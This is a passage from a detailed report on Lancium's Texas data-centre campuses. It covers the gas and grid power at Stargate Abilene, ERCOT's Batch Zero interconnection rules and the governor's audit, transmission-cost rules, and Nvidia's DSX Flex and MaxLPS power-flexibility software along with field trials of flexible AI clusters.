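The eight buildings have their own gas plant of about 360 MW beside them. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* dates the plant's construction from December 2024 to January 2026 and lists turbines from GE Vernova and Solar Turbines, a Caterpillar company. The supercomputing specialist Lockwood notes that the permit application described a plant with no connection to the public grid, so it can serve the campus but can't sell surplus power.

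*Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Oracle calls the plant a backup and says the campus draws mainly from the grid, which includes nearby wind farms. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a visit in 2025, "We're burning gas to run this data center." Both statements could be true at different times. Cleanview suggests that the turbines may have supplied some of the power until the full grid connection was ready, and then moved to standby.

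Neither Oracle nor Crusoe has published how much of the campus's power comes from the grid and how much from the turbines. With all eight buildings at full load, the campus would use about 940 MW on average, if the Berkeley Lab's ratio of 1.145 between total use and IT load applies. The turbines could supply at most 38% of that, so the grid must provide at least 62%. Once the 1 GW substation is running, the grid can supply all of it.

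Gas's share of the campus's power is harder to judge for the spring and summer of 2026. Four buildings at full load would have needed roughly 470 MW, and the older substation could deliver only 200 MW, so the other 270 MW would have had to come from the new substation or from gas. Epoch AI thought the new substation looked nearly finished in January and complete in July, but satellite images cannot show when it began supplying power. Gas may therefore have supplied more than half of the campus's power for some months.

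### The expansion OpenAI dropped

From mid-2025, Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI discussed expanding the campus from 1.2 GW to about 2 GW. The talks failed, as Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported in March. People familiar with the matter blamed financing and OpenAI's frequent changes to its demand forecasts, according to the full article, carried by Insurance Journal (2026). They also said relations between Oracle and Crusoe were strained after winter weather disabled some of the liquid cooling and put buildings out of action for days. Both companies responded that their relationship was strong. Sachin Katti, who runs OpenAI's computing infrastructure, said the company had considered expanding the site but decided to put the capacity elsewhere.

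According to the same unnamed sources, Nvidia then paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and helped bring in Meta as a possible tenant, to keep chips from its rival AMD from filling the new buildings. Meta had agreed a month earlier to deploy 6 GW of AMD equipment. Nvidia did not respond to Bloomberg's questions, and Tom's Hardware noted that nobody had confirmed a deal between Meta and Crusoe.

Microsoft, which had lost its place in the original chain of leases, took the space instead. On 27 March 2026, about three weeks after the first reports of the failed talks, Crusoe (2026) announced a 900 MW campus for Microsoft next to the existing one used by OpenAI. It will have two buildings, each with an IT load of 336 MW, and Crusoe expects to switch on the first in mid-2027. The new campus would bring the full site to 2.1 GW.

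No public evidence shows that Nvidia helped recruit Microsoft, and Crusoe has not said whose chips the new buildings will hold or what became of the deposit. But if Bloomberg's sources are right, Nvidia was already paying to influence the choice of tenant on a Lancium campus five months before it invested in Lancium. The $150 million price was low, equal to the gross profit on 10 MW of chips at about $15 billion per gigawatt.

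The quick replacement is good for Lancium because it suggests that a site like Abilene does not stay empty for long. The power arrangements are less encouraging. Crusoe plans to build a 900 MW power plant on the site, equal in capacity to the whole Microsoft campus, and to install batteries. It says the plant will be dedicated to the campus but will also support the grid, so it is unclear how much grid power Microsoft will use. If the plant supplies most of the campus's power, close to a quarter of Lancium's leased capacity will depend less on the grid connections that make Lancium's land scarce, and Lancium may be earning less per megawatt there than on the first 1.2 GW.

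### Taxes, jobs and rents in Abilene

To attract the data centre, Abilene agreed to collect only 15% of its property tax on the site for the first ten years, according to Quartz (2026). Estimates of the remaining revenue differ widely. City manager Robert Hanna expected about $90 million over 20 years, or $4.5 million a year. The Development Corporation of Abilene's *Project Radiance* (2025) estimates that all eight buildings will bring the city $22.6 million a year for 20 years, equal to 32% of its budgeted property tax, and the county another $18 million a year.

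The development corporation's total for the city, $452 million, is five times Hanna's. The project grew from two buildings to eight, so Hanna's figure may be for a smaller version of it. The corporation's estimate is probably somewhat high, since the corporation recruited Lancium and used the figure in an application for an economic-development award.

The forecasts for permanent jobs have grown with the project, from 57 in 2021 to 400 in 2025. *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (Hunt, McAfee and Walden, 2026) reports that Oracle now expects 1,000, plus 9,000 construction jobs. Even 1,000 permanent jobs would be one for every $47 million invested. The construction workers have had a larger effect so far. Quartz reports that Abilene's sales-tax revenue in 2025 was 40% above its average for the previous four years, but much of that gain could disappear when the workers leave.

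Those workers also need somewhere to live. Hunt and colleagues cite an average rent of almost $2,600 a month in August 2026, up nearly 50% in a year and higher than in Austin, the state capital. Abilene Christian University said in June that more than 100 of its incoming students had no housing for the autumn. Michael Prado, a case manager at a local shelter, said that finding a family a home used to take just over a month and now takes up to six. Abilene, which has three universities and an air force base, was already short of housing, so the data centre is not the only cause, and Prado was unsure whether to blame it. But the data centre has also slowed home building. Gene Lantrip, a local builder, told The Texas Tribune that a house takes two months longer to build than before because data centres draw on the same electricians.

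City leaders say the project has helped many small businesses and will bring in millions of dollars a year even after the tax breaks, according to TIME. On Abilene's main shopping streets, Hunt and colleagues found that a brewery had more customers, while a theatre, a coffee shop and a delicatessen had noticed no change. Lexi Smith, whose family lives across the road from the campus, complained of traffic, damaged roads and worse air and water, and said the house no longer had any value as a home.

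Water use is probably the easiest objection for the companies to answer. The cooling system recirculates water instead of evaporating it, and according to the project, the first fill takes 8 million gallons, about what a large office uses in a year (The Texas Tribune, 2026). That figure excludes later top-ups, but a closed system should need few of them.

Emissions depend on how often the turbines run. A gas turbine of this kind emits roughly half a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. The 360 MW plant would emit about 1.6 million tonnes a year at constant full power, but about 80,000 tonnes as a backup running 5% of the time. Microsoft's plant matters more because it is far larger and may run most of the time. If it burned gas in similar turbines at constant full power, it would add almost 4 million tonnes a year.

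Data-centre companies have also tried to win over towns with gifts. Lozano Carver (2026), in *To win over locals, data centers pump $340M into rural Texas projects*, counted more than $343 million in donations and local investments across Texas, much of it in places that had fought data centres. The total includes a $3 million water tower in Turkey, Texas, where Lancium also has a site. It is probably an undercount, and is less than 1% of the investment planned for Abilene's first eight buildings.

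## The Childress campus and how a grid connection is won in Texas

The last $1 billion of Nvidia's reported investment depends on more of Lancium's campuses meeting thresholds that include grid connections. One campus still to be built is at Childress, in north-west Texas. On 15 July 2026 Lancium and Crusoe, its partner at Abilene, announced a 1 GW data-centre campus there on 270 acres. According to Crusoe (2026), Lancium will supply the powered land and Crusoe the data centre, as at Abilene. The tenant is an unnamed hyperscaler. The companies also plan solar panels and batteries on the site, and expect more than 100 permanent jobs.

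Construction was due to begin in the third quarter. By early December neither company had publicly reported breaking ground, though work may have started without a public statement. Neither had given the size of the first phase or an opening date, two details that BTW Media found missing from the announcement.

Nineteen days after the announcement, Governor Abbott paused new data-centre connections, and neither company has said whether the pause affects Childress. The Information counted the campus among the 4 GW of Lancium's capacity that already has power, but construction had not begun, so the site can hardly have had a live line. More likely, the utility has agreed to the connection and Lancium still has to complete the later steps of the Texas procedure.

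### The queue and how much of it is real

ERCOT operates the grid that serves most of Texas, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas oversees ERCOT and the utilities. Their rules treat a site of 75 MW or more as a large load. Requests to connect large loads totalled 63 GW at the end of 2024 and 226 GW by November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. Requests from the utility Oncor then took the total past 410 GW, as RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) reported in April. By mid-2026 the total was more than 438 GW, nearly 90% of it for data centres, according to ERCOT (2026). ERCOT's record peak demand is 85.5 GW, set in August 2023.

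A company only had to fill out an information form to join the queue, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*, so a developer that needed one site could file for several and keep whichever got power first. ERCOT received 225 requests in 2025, under a procedure meant for 40 to 50. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives the breakdown for April 2026.

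| Stage in April 2026 | Capacity | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321 GW | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 GW | 21% |
| Had met ERCOT's planning requirements | 22 GW | 5% |
| Had permission to switch on, not yet operating | 3.2 GW | 0.7% |
| Running | 5.9 GW | 1.3% |

There is no reliable figure for how much of this developers will build, but a national forecast gives a rough upper limit. The Berkeley Lab's central forecast implies about 148 GW of data centre connections across the United States by 2030. Developers have requested about 390 GW for data centres in the Texas queue. On that forecast, even if every American data centre were in Texas, well over half of the requested capacity would not be connected by 2030.

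At the low end, the energy-data company Enverus estimated that 55 projects totalling 21.7 GW would qualify for the first group that ERCOT studies under its new rules. That looks too low, because Walton (2026) reports in *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection* that this one utility expected 14 GW of its customers' projects to be eligible. For the early 2030s, 40 to 50 GW, or roughly a tenth of the queue, seems a reasonable guess, though eligible projects can still fail and new ones will join.

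### Senate Bill 6 and the move to batches

Senate Bill 6, which Texas passed in 2025, requires the commission to set standard financial commitments for large loads and to decide when a utility may give one customer's reserved capacity to someone else. Under a House committee's version of the bill, published by the Texas Legislature, a utility that has approved a connection and received the customer's payment must keep that capacity for the customer unless it later refunds the money.

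ERCOT and the utilities used to study requests one at a time, which caused a separate problem that the law did not solve. Suppose the lines in one area can carry another 1 GW. A developer asks for 700 MW, and the study shows that the lines can carry it. A second developer then asks for 500 MW nearby, and the two projects together would overload a line. If the second project is likely to connect sooner, the first project's study is out of date and the engineers have to repeat it. ERCOT found that, with hundreds of requests, new projects repeatedly risked invalidating the studies of projects that were further along.

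In a batch study, ERCOT models all the eligible projects together, works out which lines the group needs, and divides the available capacity among the projects. ERCOT is the first American grid operator to allocate power to large users this way. Its board adopted the rules on 2 June 2026, and the commission approved them on 18 June. The first group is called Batch Zero, and ERCOT will accept applications for the next group from the summer of 2027.

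### From application to live power

A developer applies through its local utility. Under standards that the commission drafted in March 2026, it must pay for the study and show that it controls the land. For Batch Zero, most developers had to deliver their technical studies and sworn statements by 10 July, and the utilities had until 24 July to forward them, according to ERCOT's *Large Load Integration*. ERCOT classifies projects as "base load" if they have already completed the older studies or meet similar tests, and these projects keep the capacity they received through the earlier work. Less advanced projects are classified as "studied load" and compete for the remaining capacity. The rest have to wait for a later batch.

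The Information thought the sites in Lancium's 15 GW pipeline were well placed because American Electric Power had finished the required studies, which is one of the main ways to qualify as base load. But 15 GW is more than two-thirds of what Enverus expected for all of Batch Zero, which would also have to include CenterPoint's 14 GW, mostly around Houston. Either Enverus's estimate was far too low or much of Lancium's pipeline will wait for a later batch. Neither ERCOT nor Lancium has published how Lancium's sites were sorted.

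The study covers each year from 2028 to 2032. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Interconnection Study Scope* (2026) lists three conditions to study: the summer peak, a period without solar power, and an autumn peak that allows for maintenance. A project in the study may get all the power it asked for, part of it, or none until a later batch. ERCOT planned to issue these allocations in the spring of 2027. Developers that generate some of their own power, or let ERCOT cut their consumption when local lines are full, can connect a larger load or connect sooner.

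The developer then posts a deposit, which the March draft set at $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for 1 GW. If the developer withdraws or misses a milestone by more than six months, the utility deducts its costs and returns only 20% of the remainder, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. The developer can recover the full balance only after the site has run at its contracted peak for five years. The commission reduced the non-refundable fees in June, according to Webb (2026) in *Texas approves plan to review first batch of data centers*, so these terms may have softened.

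At the draft rate, security for all 15 GW of Lancium's pipeline would be $750 million, more than a third of Nvidia's reported first payment. Tenants or builders may provide some of that, and Lancium could use bank guarantees for part of it if the final rule allows them. But deposits this large are a plausible reason for a power developer to want a rich shareholder just before the commitment deadline, which ERCOT's June calendar puts in June 2027.

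ERCOT then publishes a final transmission plan, due in autumn 2027, and the utilities build the lines in it. Costs can change considerably before that. Oncor estimated that a project to connect new customers and strengthen the grid south of Dallas would cost $1.2 billion. The version ERCOT recommended after its own review would cost $2.9 billion (ERCOT, 2026). While the utilities build the lines, the developer builds its substation, for which it should have ordered the transformers years earlier.

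Once a substation is finished, the utility and the developer must send ERCOT a separate request to energise the site, and ERCOT must approve it before any power flows. The 3.2 GW in the April table had passed this step but was not yet running, so even a live connection can go unused until the building or its computers are ready.

### Where a project can fail or slip

On 3 September 2026 ERCOT told the utilities how it had provisionally sorted their projects. Any project may lose its place if it fails verification, does not correct faulty model data, or needs an exception that the commission refuses to grant, according to ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026). ERCOT also declined to request some exceptions that developers wanted. A developer that ERCOT had moved from base load to studied load had three business days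 to dispute the change, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026).

Those notices were almost four weeks late because Governor Abbott ordered ERCOT and the commission on 3 August to audit every data centre waiting to connect. Patel (2026) reports in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* that projects could lose access to the grid if they do not disclose their owners, finances, water use and effect on the community. ERCOT responded to the order the same day by withholding the classifications it had promised for 7 August. The audit then grew from the 300 projects the state expected to examine at most in mid-August, according to Cobler (2026) in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*, to the more than 400 data centres ERCOT was preparing to survey a month later, according to Weber (2026) in *ERCOT to survey more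 than 400 data centers*.

ERCOT aims to file its audit report on 10 December, so developers do not yet know who will fail the audit (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). Some signs suggest that Texas wants to vet projects rather than stop them. In November state environmental regulators resumed reviewing data-centre permits, though these are separate from grid approvals (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). Several developers, including Skybox and the Bitcoin miner Mara, have publicly accepted Abbott's standards (Patel, 2026, *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*). However, Abbott is leaving office, and his successor may want something different.

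Even an approval can come with strict conditions. Crusoe has been developing two data centres that share a grid connection with the Goodnight wind farm in Texas. On 24 July the commission approved the second (260 MW) on condition that both switch off, without compensation, when ERCOT tells them to in an emergency. Crusoe objected that it would have to shed 525.5 MW to protect a wind farm that produces at most 265.5 MW, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update*. The commission answered that both data centres draw on the same wind farm, so cutting only one would not free the wind farm's output for the grid.

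A project can also have power but no customer. Collins (2026) reports in *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan* that Crusoe paused a data centre in Wyoming after failing to win tenants, including Google. Childress is safer if the unnamed hyperscaler has signed a firm lease, but the announcement does not quite establish this. It describes the campus as built to meet that company's needs and gives no lease terms.

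### What a place in the queue is worth

Projects in Batch Zero share the grid's existing capacity. Webb reports that those in later batches may have to wait years for new lines, which is why developers were eager to get into Batch Zero.

A rough price for delay comes from the research firm BNEF. It estimated that the audit could hold up 49.8 GW of data centres and cost them as much as $15 billion, as Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, reports. That is up to $300 million per gigawatt. Now consider a developer that has posted $50 million for a 1 GW site but isn't sure it will build. If it keeps its place and never builds, it loses at least $40 million. If it gives the place up and later finds a tenant, it might lose $300 million. Keeping the place is the better bet whenever the chance of building, *p*, satisfies

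*p* × $300 million > (1 − *p*) × $40 million,

which is true for any *p* above about 12%. Missing a batch could cost more than the audit's delay, and the threshold would then be lower still. A deposit of $50,000 per megawatt should therefore drive out people who filed a form on the off chance, but a well-funded developer could still hold several sites and expect to build on only a few of them.

The higher cost of entry probably helps Lancium. Its main product is a place near the front of the queue for a grid connection, and rules that remove weaker rivals make such places scarcer. But Lancium has to raise the money before it sells the product, so the advantage depends on having investors who can wait.

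### Who pays for the lines

Every utility on the ERCOT grid currently pays a share of the cost of all the transmission lines and passes it on to its customers. The share depends on how much power those customers draw at four moments, the peaks of June, July, August and September. According to Mondaq's *Request for Comments on Texas PUCT Draft Report Regarding Transmission Cost Recovery*, staff at the Public Utility Commission of Texas found that this method missed winter shortages. It also rewards anyone who can switch off for four short periods. A 1 GW data centre that ran through all four would account for about 1.2% of demand at a peak of 85.5 GW. If it shut down for them, it would pay no share and everyone else would cover the difference. Texas had about $32.6 billion of transmission projects in progress in February 2026, and the data centre's 1.2% would come to roughly $380 million before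 financing costs.

The commission proposed new rules in July, in its *Proposal for Publication of Amendments* (2026). The four summer peaks would become twelve monthly ones. A large load would also have a minimum bill, based on the highest of three figures:

- the peak demand in its contract
- its own highest demand in the past year
- its average demand at the twelve monthly peaks

Billing would start when the utility made the capacity available, whether or not the customer had started using it, and would last at least 20 years. BTW Media reported that the commission expected to finish the rule by December, but there was no public sign of its adoption by early that month.

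Under this proposal, a data centre that opens two years late pays for the lines in the meantime. The outcome is less clear if it never opens. The customer would still owe 240 monthly payments, but a developer can put each site in a separate company with few other assets. If that company went bankrupt, the utility would have little beyond the security. Forfeited security goes towards reducing other customers' rates, but $50 million is at most 4% of the cost of the project south of Dallas. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because that project serves more than one customer. Unless the utility found another user for the line, households and other businesses would pay for most of what the security did not cover.

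That risk is central to the case for consumers, who did not ask for the new lines and can't easily avoid paying for them. The commission accepts much of that case. According to Texas Policy Research's *Texas PUC Responds to Abbott on Data Centers*, it concluded that existing customers would bear a growing share of the cost if the rules stayed the same. In June Abbott told the commission to make data centres fully fund the electric infrastructure they need. His audit covers whether data centres are "paying their own way", but the Texas Observer points out that this question concerns tax breaks and public grants, and that grid costs are left to the rulemaking.

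Developers object most strongly to committing money before they know what they will get. According to the National Law Review, the March draft required security before anyone had fully studied whether the connection was feasible. The publication also warns that proving site control could disqualify a developer from local tax incentives, because many programmes exclude companies that have already committed to a location. In *PGRR Comments* (2026), a filing on the batch rules, the industry group TEBA asked ERCOT to remove a signed-contract requirement from some routes to base load.

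The complaint about timing is weaker now that ERCOT's calendar puts the main commitment after the allocation. But Enverus lists a security deadline of 15 July 2026, so some developers may have had to pay before the study as well. The minimum bill is harder to judge. If data centres typically use half of the capacity they request, as the Berkeley Lab estimates, many would pay for about twice the power they draw on average. But the utility has to build lines for the amount in the contract, and a developer can lower its bill by asking for less. The commission has asked whether the minimum should fall over the 20 years, which would reduce what a shrinking data centre pays, at other customers' expense.

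If Lancium signs for the connection at Childress and Crusoe's buildings are late, Lancium would owe the minimum bill for power that nobody is using. Its lease may require Crusoe or the tenant to cover that cost, but the lease is private.

### One 1 GW request, from 2026 to 2049

The table follows an imaginary 1 GW project that had finished some of its studies by the summer of 2026. The dates up to December 2026 are real, and those in 2027 come from the calendar ERCOT published in June, before the audit. Everything after 2027 is an assumption, including the amounts of power. The payments follow the draft rules.

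| Date | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2026 | Application | The developer gives the utility its technical studies |
| 24 July 2026 | Application | The utility forwards the file to ERCOT |
| 3 August 2026 | Pause | Abbott orders the audit, and ERCOT holds back its decision |
| 3 September 2026 | Sorting | ERCOT provisionally accepts the project as studied load |
| Autumn 2026 | Verification | The developer answers questions from ERCOT under oath |
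| 10 December 2026 | Audit | ERCOT's target date for its report to the governor |
| Spring 2027 | Study result | ERCOT offers 400 MW from 2029 and the full 1 GW from 2031 |
| June 2027 | Deposit | The developer posts $50 million and proves that it controls the site |
| Autumn 2027 | Upgrades | ERCOT publishes the final plan, and the utility starts on the lines |
| 2029 | Approval and switching on | ERCOT approves the first 400 MW, and the minimum bill begins |
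| 2031 | Full power | The new lines open, and the bill rises to 1 GW |
| 2036 | Refund | After five years at full demand, the developer recovers its deposit |
| 2049 | End of the minimum bill | The 20 years that began with the first 400 MW run out |

If ERCOT had accepted the project as base load, the developer would have kept the full 1 GW from its earlier studies instead of waiting for an offer in the spring. If ERCOT had excluded it, the developer could not have applied again until the summer of 2027.

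The date when Nvidia's $1 billion falls due could depend on what "grid hookups" means in its agreement with Lancium. If it means an allocation from ERCOT, a project like this one could qualify in the spring of 2027. If it means live power, the project would not qualify until 2029, or 2031 if Nvidia insisted on the full gigawatt.

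## Varying a campus's power use

A campus that lets ERCOT cut its power use in return for a larger or earlier connection is a flexible load, meaning it can cut or shift its consumption when the grid operator asks or when prices rise. Grid planners must plan for the few hours of highest demand, so a campus that uses less power in those hours needs fewer new lines and power plants. Lancium built its first business on this technique. Its announcement with Nvidia, as BIC Magazine printed it, names two products that extend it. DSX Flex adjusts a data centre's consumption to the state of the grid. DSX MaxLPS is meant to let a data centre run up to 40% more GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, within the same power limit.

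### Lancium's control software

Lancium first used its software to raise and lower the consumption of Bitcoin mines in response to power prices and ERCOT's instructions. A mine that earns $80 from each megawatt-hour it uses, for example, is better off idle whenever a megawatt-hour costs more than that.

The operator can also earn a fee for standing by. ERCOT buys reserves for each hour of the following day and pays for them by the megawatt, whether or not it uses them. A large user can sell reserves alongside power plants if it can follow ERCOT's instructions, which may change every five minutes. At an assumed price of $5 per megawatt per hour, 100 MW on standby all year would bring in about $4.4 million. A user that switches off at the four summer peaks also avoids its share of Texas's transmission costs, although the rule proposed in July would remove much of that saving.

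Lancium obtained a US patent on part of this method in 2020 (number 10,608,433). The patent describes a contract that gives a power company the right to reduce a site's supply during set hours. In return for payment, the site commits to using at least a minimum amount of power in each of those hours, so that there is power use to cut. The control system weighs conditions such as the power price against the value of the computing, and sets a consumption target for each hour at or above the minimum.

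AI work is harder to interrupt. A training run, in which a model learns from data, saves its progress at intervals, so an operator can pause it and resume from the last saved copy. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) can also wait, as can batch inference, in which a model processes many requests with nobody waiting for the answers. But live inference answers users as they ask, and Mughees, Li and colleagues conclude in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) that operators generally cannot delay such requests without breaking their promises on response time.

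Lancium can also achieve the same reduction in grid demand without cutting the computers' power use. According to Larner, on-site batteries, solar panels and backup generators power the most important work when ERCOT asks a site to take less from the grid.

### How DSX Flex handles a request

A utility might ask a 1 GW campus to use 200 MW less between 5 and 8 in the evening. The request usually arrives through a specialist software company. According to Nvidia's documentation, DSX Flex checks the request against the site's commitments to the utility and converts it into a power target with a start and end time. A messaging system called DSX Exchange passes the target to Dynamic Power Software, which is part of MaxLPS. That program sets a power limit for each GPU through a management chip on its server, reads the GPU's power consumption, and adjusts the limits every few seconds. DSX Flex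 reports the result back, though the site's meters determine whether the campus met its commitment.

Dynamic Power Software controls power, while other programs schedule jobs. It can slow every chip in a hall, but pausing one unimportant job so that the rest run at full speed requires a scheduler that can identify individual jobs.

Nvidia tells customers that a credible commitment to flexible power use can help them get more megawatts approved, or get them earlier, depending on local rules. The software may not yet be dependable enough to support such a commitment. Nvidia offers Dynamic Power Software and DSX Exchange as developer previews (early releases for testing) and describes the response to power events as "best-effort". A utility needs more certainty than that to rely on a campus's promise to cut consumption instead of building a power line.

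### What the 40% claim depends on

MaxLPS, short for Maximum Land Power Shell, deals with the gap between the power a data centre reserves and the power it uses. Designers normally reserve enough for every rack to run at its maximum at once. Racks rarely do, and the power one rack leaves unused cannot go to another. In an example from Nvidia, 170 kW of a 540 kW budget goes unused, and sharing it makes room for one more rack. MaxLPS also includes power settings for different kinds of work and a cooling design that works with water at 45°C, so it needs chillers less often.

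Running 1.4 times as many chips on a fixed power budget leaves each chip with an average of 71% (1 ÷ 1.4) of the power first set aside for it. A chip loses output only if it needed more than that, and one that was using its full allocation has to run on 29% less power.

Inference often falls into the first group, because a chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a model on two Nvidia Blackwell GPUs that can each draw 600 W. Each chip drew about 420 W while the model solved mathematics problems one at a time. A limit of 400 W did not slow the work, but a limit of 300 W cut output to about a third. On this chip, 71% of the reservation would be 429 W, which is enough for this work, but a much lower limit would slow it.

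Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, found more room to cut power on the H200, an older Nvidia chip rated at 700 W. When it handled single requests or batches of short answers, the chip drew less than 300 W, and limits as low as 280 W changed its output by less than 3%. When it wrote many long answers at once, it drew nearly 700 W, and the 280 W limit cut output by up to 44%. Their software left the chip idle between steps, so a busy commercial service probably has less power to spare than most of these measurements suggest.

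Nvidia's own tests, also on inference, came close to the advertised 40%, which is its projection for Vera Rubin, the newer generation. On Nvidia's GB200 racks, MaxLPS reduced the power reserved for each rack from 125 kW to 90 kW without reducing output, which allows 39% more racks on the same power. On Vera Rubin, the reservation fell from 136 kW to 101 kW, which allows 35% more.

Training loses more output under a power limit. The limit mainly slows calculation on these chips and leaves memory speed almost unchanged, and training does more calculation for each piece of data it fetches. *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in 131 training runs on up to 32 H200s. Its index is the percentage cut in power divided by the percentage loss of output, averaged over several power limits. A job with an index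 of 2 loses 1% of its output for every 2% cut in power. Every job scored above 1, so on average its output fell by a smaller percentage than its power.

The table applies their index to a chip that was using all its reserved power and now gets 29% less. "Dense" models use all their parameters for every word, while "mixture-of-experts" models use only some.

| Training job | Index | Output lost per chip | Gain from 1.4 times the chips |
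|---|---|---|---|
| Least flexible job | 1.10 | 26% | 4% |
| Dense models, median | 1.27 | 22% | 9% |
| Mixture-of-experts, initial training, median | 1.43 | 20% | 12% |
| Mixture-of-experts, fine-tuning, median | 2.10 | 14% | 21% |
| Most flexible job | 2.67 | 11% | 25% |

These figures are rough because the index averages over mild and severe limits, and somewhat optimistic because it covers only the GPUs' power. If GPUs draw 60% of a server's power and nothing else in it can use less, cutting the server's power by 29% requires cutting the GPUs' power by 48%. Luo and colleagues measured a GPU share of 55% to 59%, but their server had unusually large conventional processors. The share is probably higher in Nvidia's dense racks.

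Even so, the table shows that Nvidia's interests differ from those of a tenant that mostly trains models. Nvidia would sell 40% more chips for the site, but a tenant training a dense model would get only about 9% more output, so each extra chip would add about a fifth of what a normal chip produces. The extra chips could still be worth buying if the tenant has no other way to get power, but few tenants would choose this arrangement if another site were available. For inference with plenty of slack, the tenant's output could rise by close to 40%.

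Chips can share power only when they need it at different times. Mughees and colleagues describe how thousands of chips in a large training run work in step, so their power use peaks together and leaves little spare power to share. Nvidia acknowledges that training leaves less headroom than inference. It advises owners to build the space, cooling and network for the full number of racks, leave some positions empty while a site mainly trains models, and fill them as inference takes over. At a Lancium campus that opens with a large training run, much of the extra 40% might therefore arrive years later.

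MaxLPS can also increase the output lost when a campus uses DSX Flex. If every chip already runs on 71% of its reservation, a further 25% cut for the grid leaves each with 54%. For the chips Luo and colleagues tested, that is about 320 W, close to the 300 W at which output collapsed. An operator would lose less output by pausing some jobs completely than by reducing power to all of them.

### Field tests

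Most of the public evidence that AI clusters can cut power on request comes from Emerald AI, an American company in which Nvidia has invested. Its Conductor software can limit the power of individual chips, pause jobs, or give a job fewer chips. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, held in Phoenix, Arizona, on two days of high demand in May 2025. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, 2026) gives the results of a London trial in December 2025. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) adds a test that moved work between two American cities.

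| Test | Chips | Cut | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, May 2025 | 256 A100s | 25% for 3 hours | All jobs stayed within their agreed slowdowns |
| London, December 2025 | 96 Blackwell Ultras, 130 kW | 10% to 40% for 2 to 10 hours | Top-priority jobs kept 98.8% of normal output during a 10-hour cut |
| Ashburn and Chicago, published June 2026 | 80 H100s in each city | Chips in Ashburn limited to 375 W for 3 hours | Answers in Ashburn began about 30 milliseconds later |

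The agreements in the Phoenix trial allowed large slowdowns. Emerald AI sorted jobs into four classes, which could lose 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% of their output over three to six hours. In one of the four mixes of jobs, 20 of the 32 servers were in the 50% class, six in the 25% class and six in the 0% class, so the whole cluster could have lost 36% of its output without breaking any agreement. The trial showed that the software could deliver an exact cut in power while protecting chosen jobs, but it did not show that the cut caused little loss of output.

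The London trial was a harder test of control. National Grid, which runs the high-voltage network in England and Wales, and the research institute EPRI sent 22 requests over five days, some without warning. The software had no information about which jobs would start or finish. It met more than 200 separate power targets, and in a replay of a 2019 lightning strike it cut the load by 30% within 40 seconds. The 98.8% figure applies only to the most important jobs during a 10% cut, when less urgent jobs took the rest of the reduction.

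The test between Ashburn, Virginia, and Chicago matters most for live inference, which an operator can't pause but may be able to send elsewhere. When the limit slowed the Ashburn chips, software routed more requests to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kW. Williams and colleagues describe this as moving 10% of live traffic, but a testing tool generated the requests. The receiving site also needs spare chips, which cost money even when idle.

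Cutting a data centre's power use too quickly can disturb the grid. In July 2026 a fault on a power line in the Northern Virginia area led data centres to disconnect more than 3 GW of load, according to Mughees and colleagues, and the sudden drop raised the voltage across the region. A large campus that cuts power on request has to do so on a schedule the grid operator can follow. In Phoenix, the utilities asked for power use to ramp down and back up over 15 minutes each way, with no surge of catch-up consumption afterwards.

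All three tests were tiny compared with a Lancium campus. The London cluster drew about 130 kW, or 1/7,700 of a gigawatt, and none of the tests had to coordinate a whole building's cooling with its chips. Aurora, a 96 MW data centre in Manassas, Virginia, should provide better evidence. S&P Global (2025) reported that Nvidia, Emerald AI and their partners planned to open it in the first half of 2026. An undated Nvidia page, *Emerald AI Showcases How Grid-Flexible AI Factories Unlock Latent Capacity*, still describes it as launching soon, and there was no public sign by early December that it had opened. The same page mentions a pilot with the local utility at one of Nvidia's own data centres in Santa Clara, California.

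### How much new load brief cuts could make room for

The best-known estimate of how much new load the grid could take if new users sometimes cut back comes from Duke University. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) added a constant new load to past hourly demand in each of 22 regions that cover most of the United States. It assumed that the new users would cut back just enough to keep each region's total below its earlier seasonal peak. The existing system could take 76 GW of new load if those users gave up 0.25% of their yearly energy, 98 GW if they gave up 0.5%, and 126 GW if they gave up 1%.

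Losing 0.5% of a year's energy is equivalent to shutting down completely for 44 hours or running at three-quarters power for 175 hours. The Phoenix paper gives a similar example, a 25% cut for up to 200 hours, and describes that as "far less than 1% of the time". 200 hours is 2.3% of the year, but the energy lost is only about 0.6%.

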